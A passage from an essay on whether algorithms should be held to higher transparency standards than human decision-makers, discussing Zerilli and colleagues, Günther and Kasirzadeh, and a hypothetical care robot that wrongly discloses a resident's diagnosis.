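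Their proposal is close to a normative case written once for each ranking, and it usefully exposes the goal to public criticism. The claim about individual decisions is harder to accept. If the care robot mistakes back exercises for a fall and tells a neighbour about the resident's diabetes, a good record over thousands of evenings may excuse the designers, but the resident may still have a legitimate complaint about the disclosure. A public goal such as "help in emergencies" can also leave the weights unstated, so design publicity would need to include the switching points.

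### Is this a double standard?

Nobody can remove a norm from a nurse and rerun the evening to see what she would do without it. John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that people demand more of algorithms than human decision-makers can provide, since human decisions are often opaque even to the people who make them. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that justifications of algorithmic decisions should take the form people accept from one another, in terms of beliefs, desires and goals, and that regulators should not insist on an account of a system's inner workings.

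They are right about people, since the shoppers who chose among identical stockings and the volunteers who defended the opposite of their own answers could not have accurately explained what caused their behavior. But those experiments also give an overseer grounds to distrust everyday reasons from any source. If a better test is available for machines, an overseer has little reason to forgo it just because it can't be used on people.

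Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, arguing that some kinds of situation call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. They apply the argument to automated transport. One consideration in their favor is that a manufacturer can copy the same weights into ten thousand care robots, whereas a nurse with odd priorities affects only her own patients. Another is that listeners may credit a robot with human concerns it doesn't have.

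Some human decision-makers are held to a higher standard. Judges have to give reasons that a higher court can review, and the legislators who set the rules have to defend them in public. Similarly, the two reports require one source to explain how the rule was applied and another to defend the rule. They mostly concern norms, alternatives and switching points, which are closer to the level of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues favour than to a map of a neural network.

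Their objection is strongest when the extra demand keeps a better machine out of use. If a care robot makes fewer serious mistakes than the tired night staff it would assist, refusing it until someone can document its weights could leave residents worse off, with carers whose priorities nobody has documented either. An overseer could reasonably accept a rougher record in that case, or from a robot that only vacuums, and insist on both reports where the robot can disclose a diagnosis to strangers.
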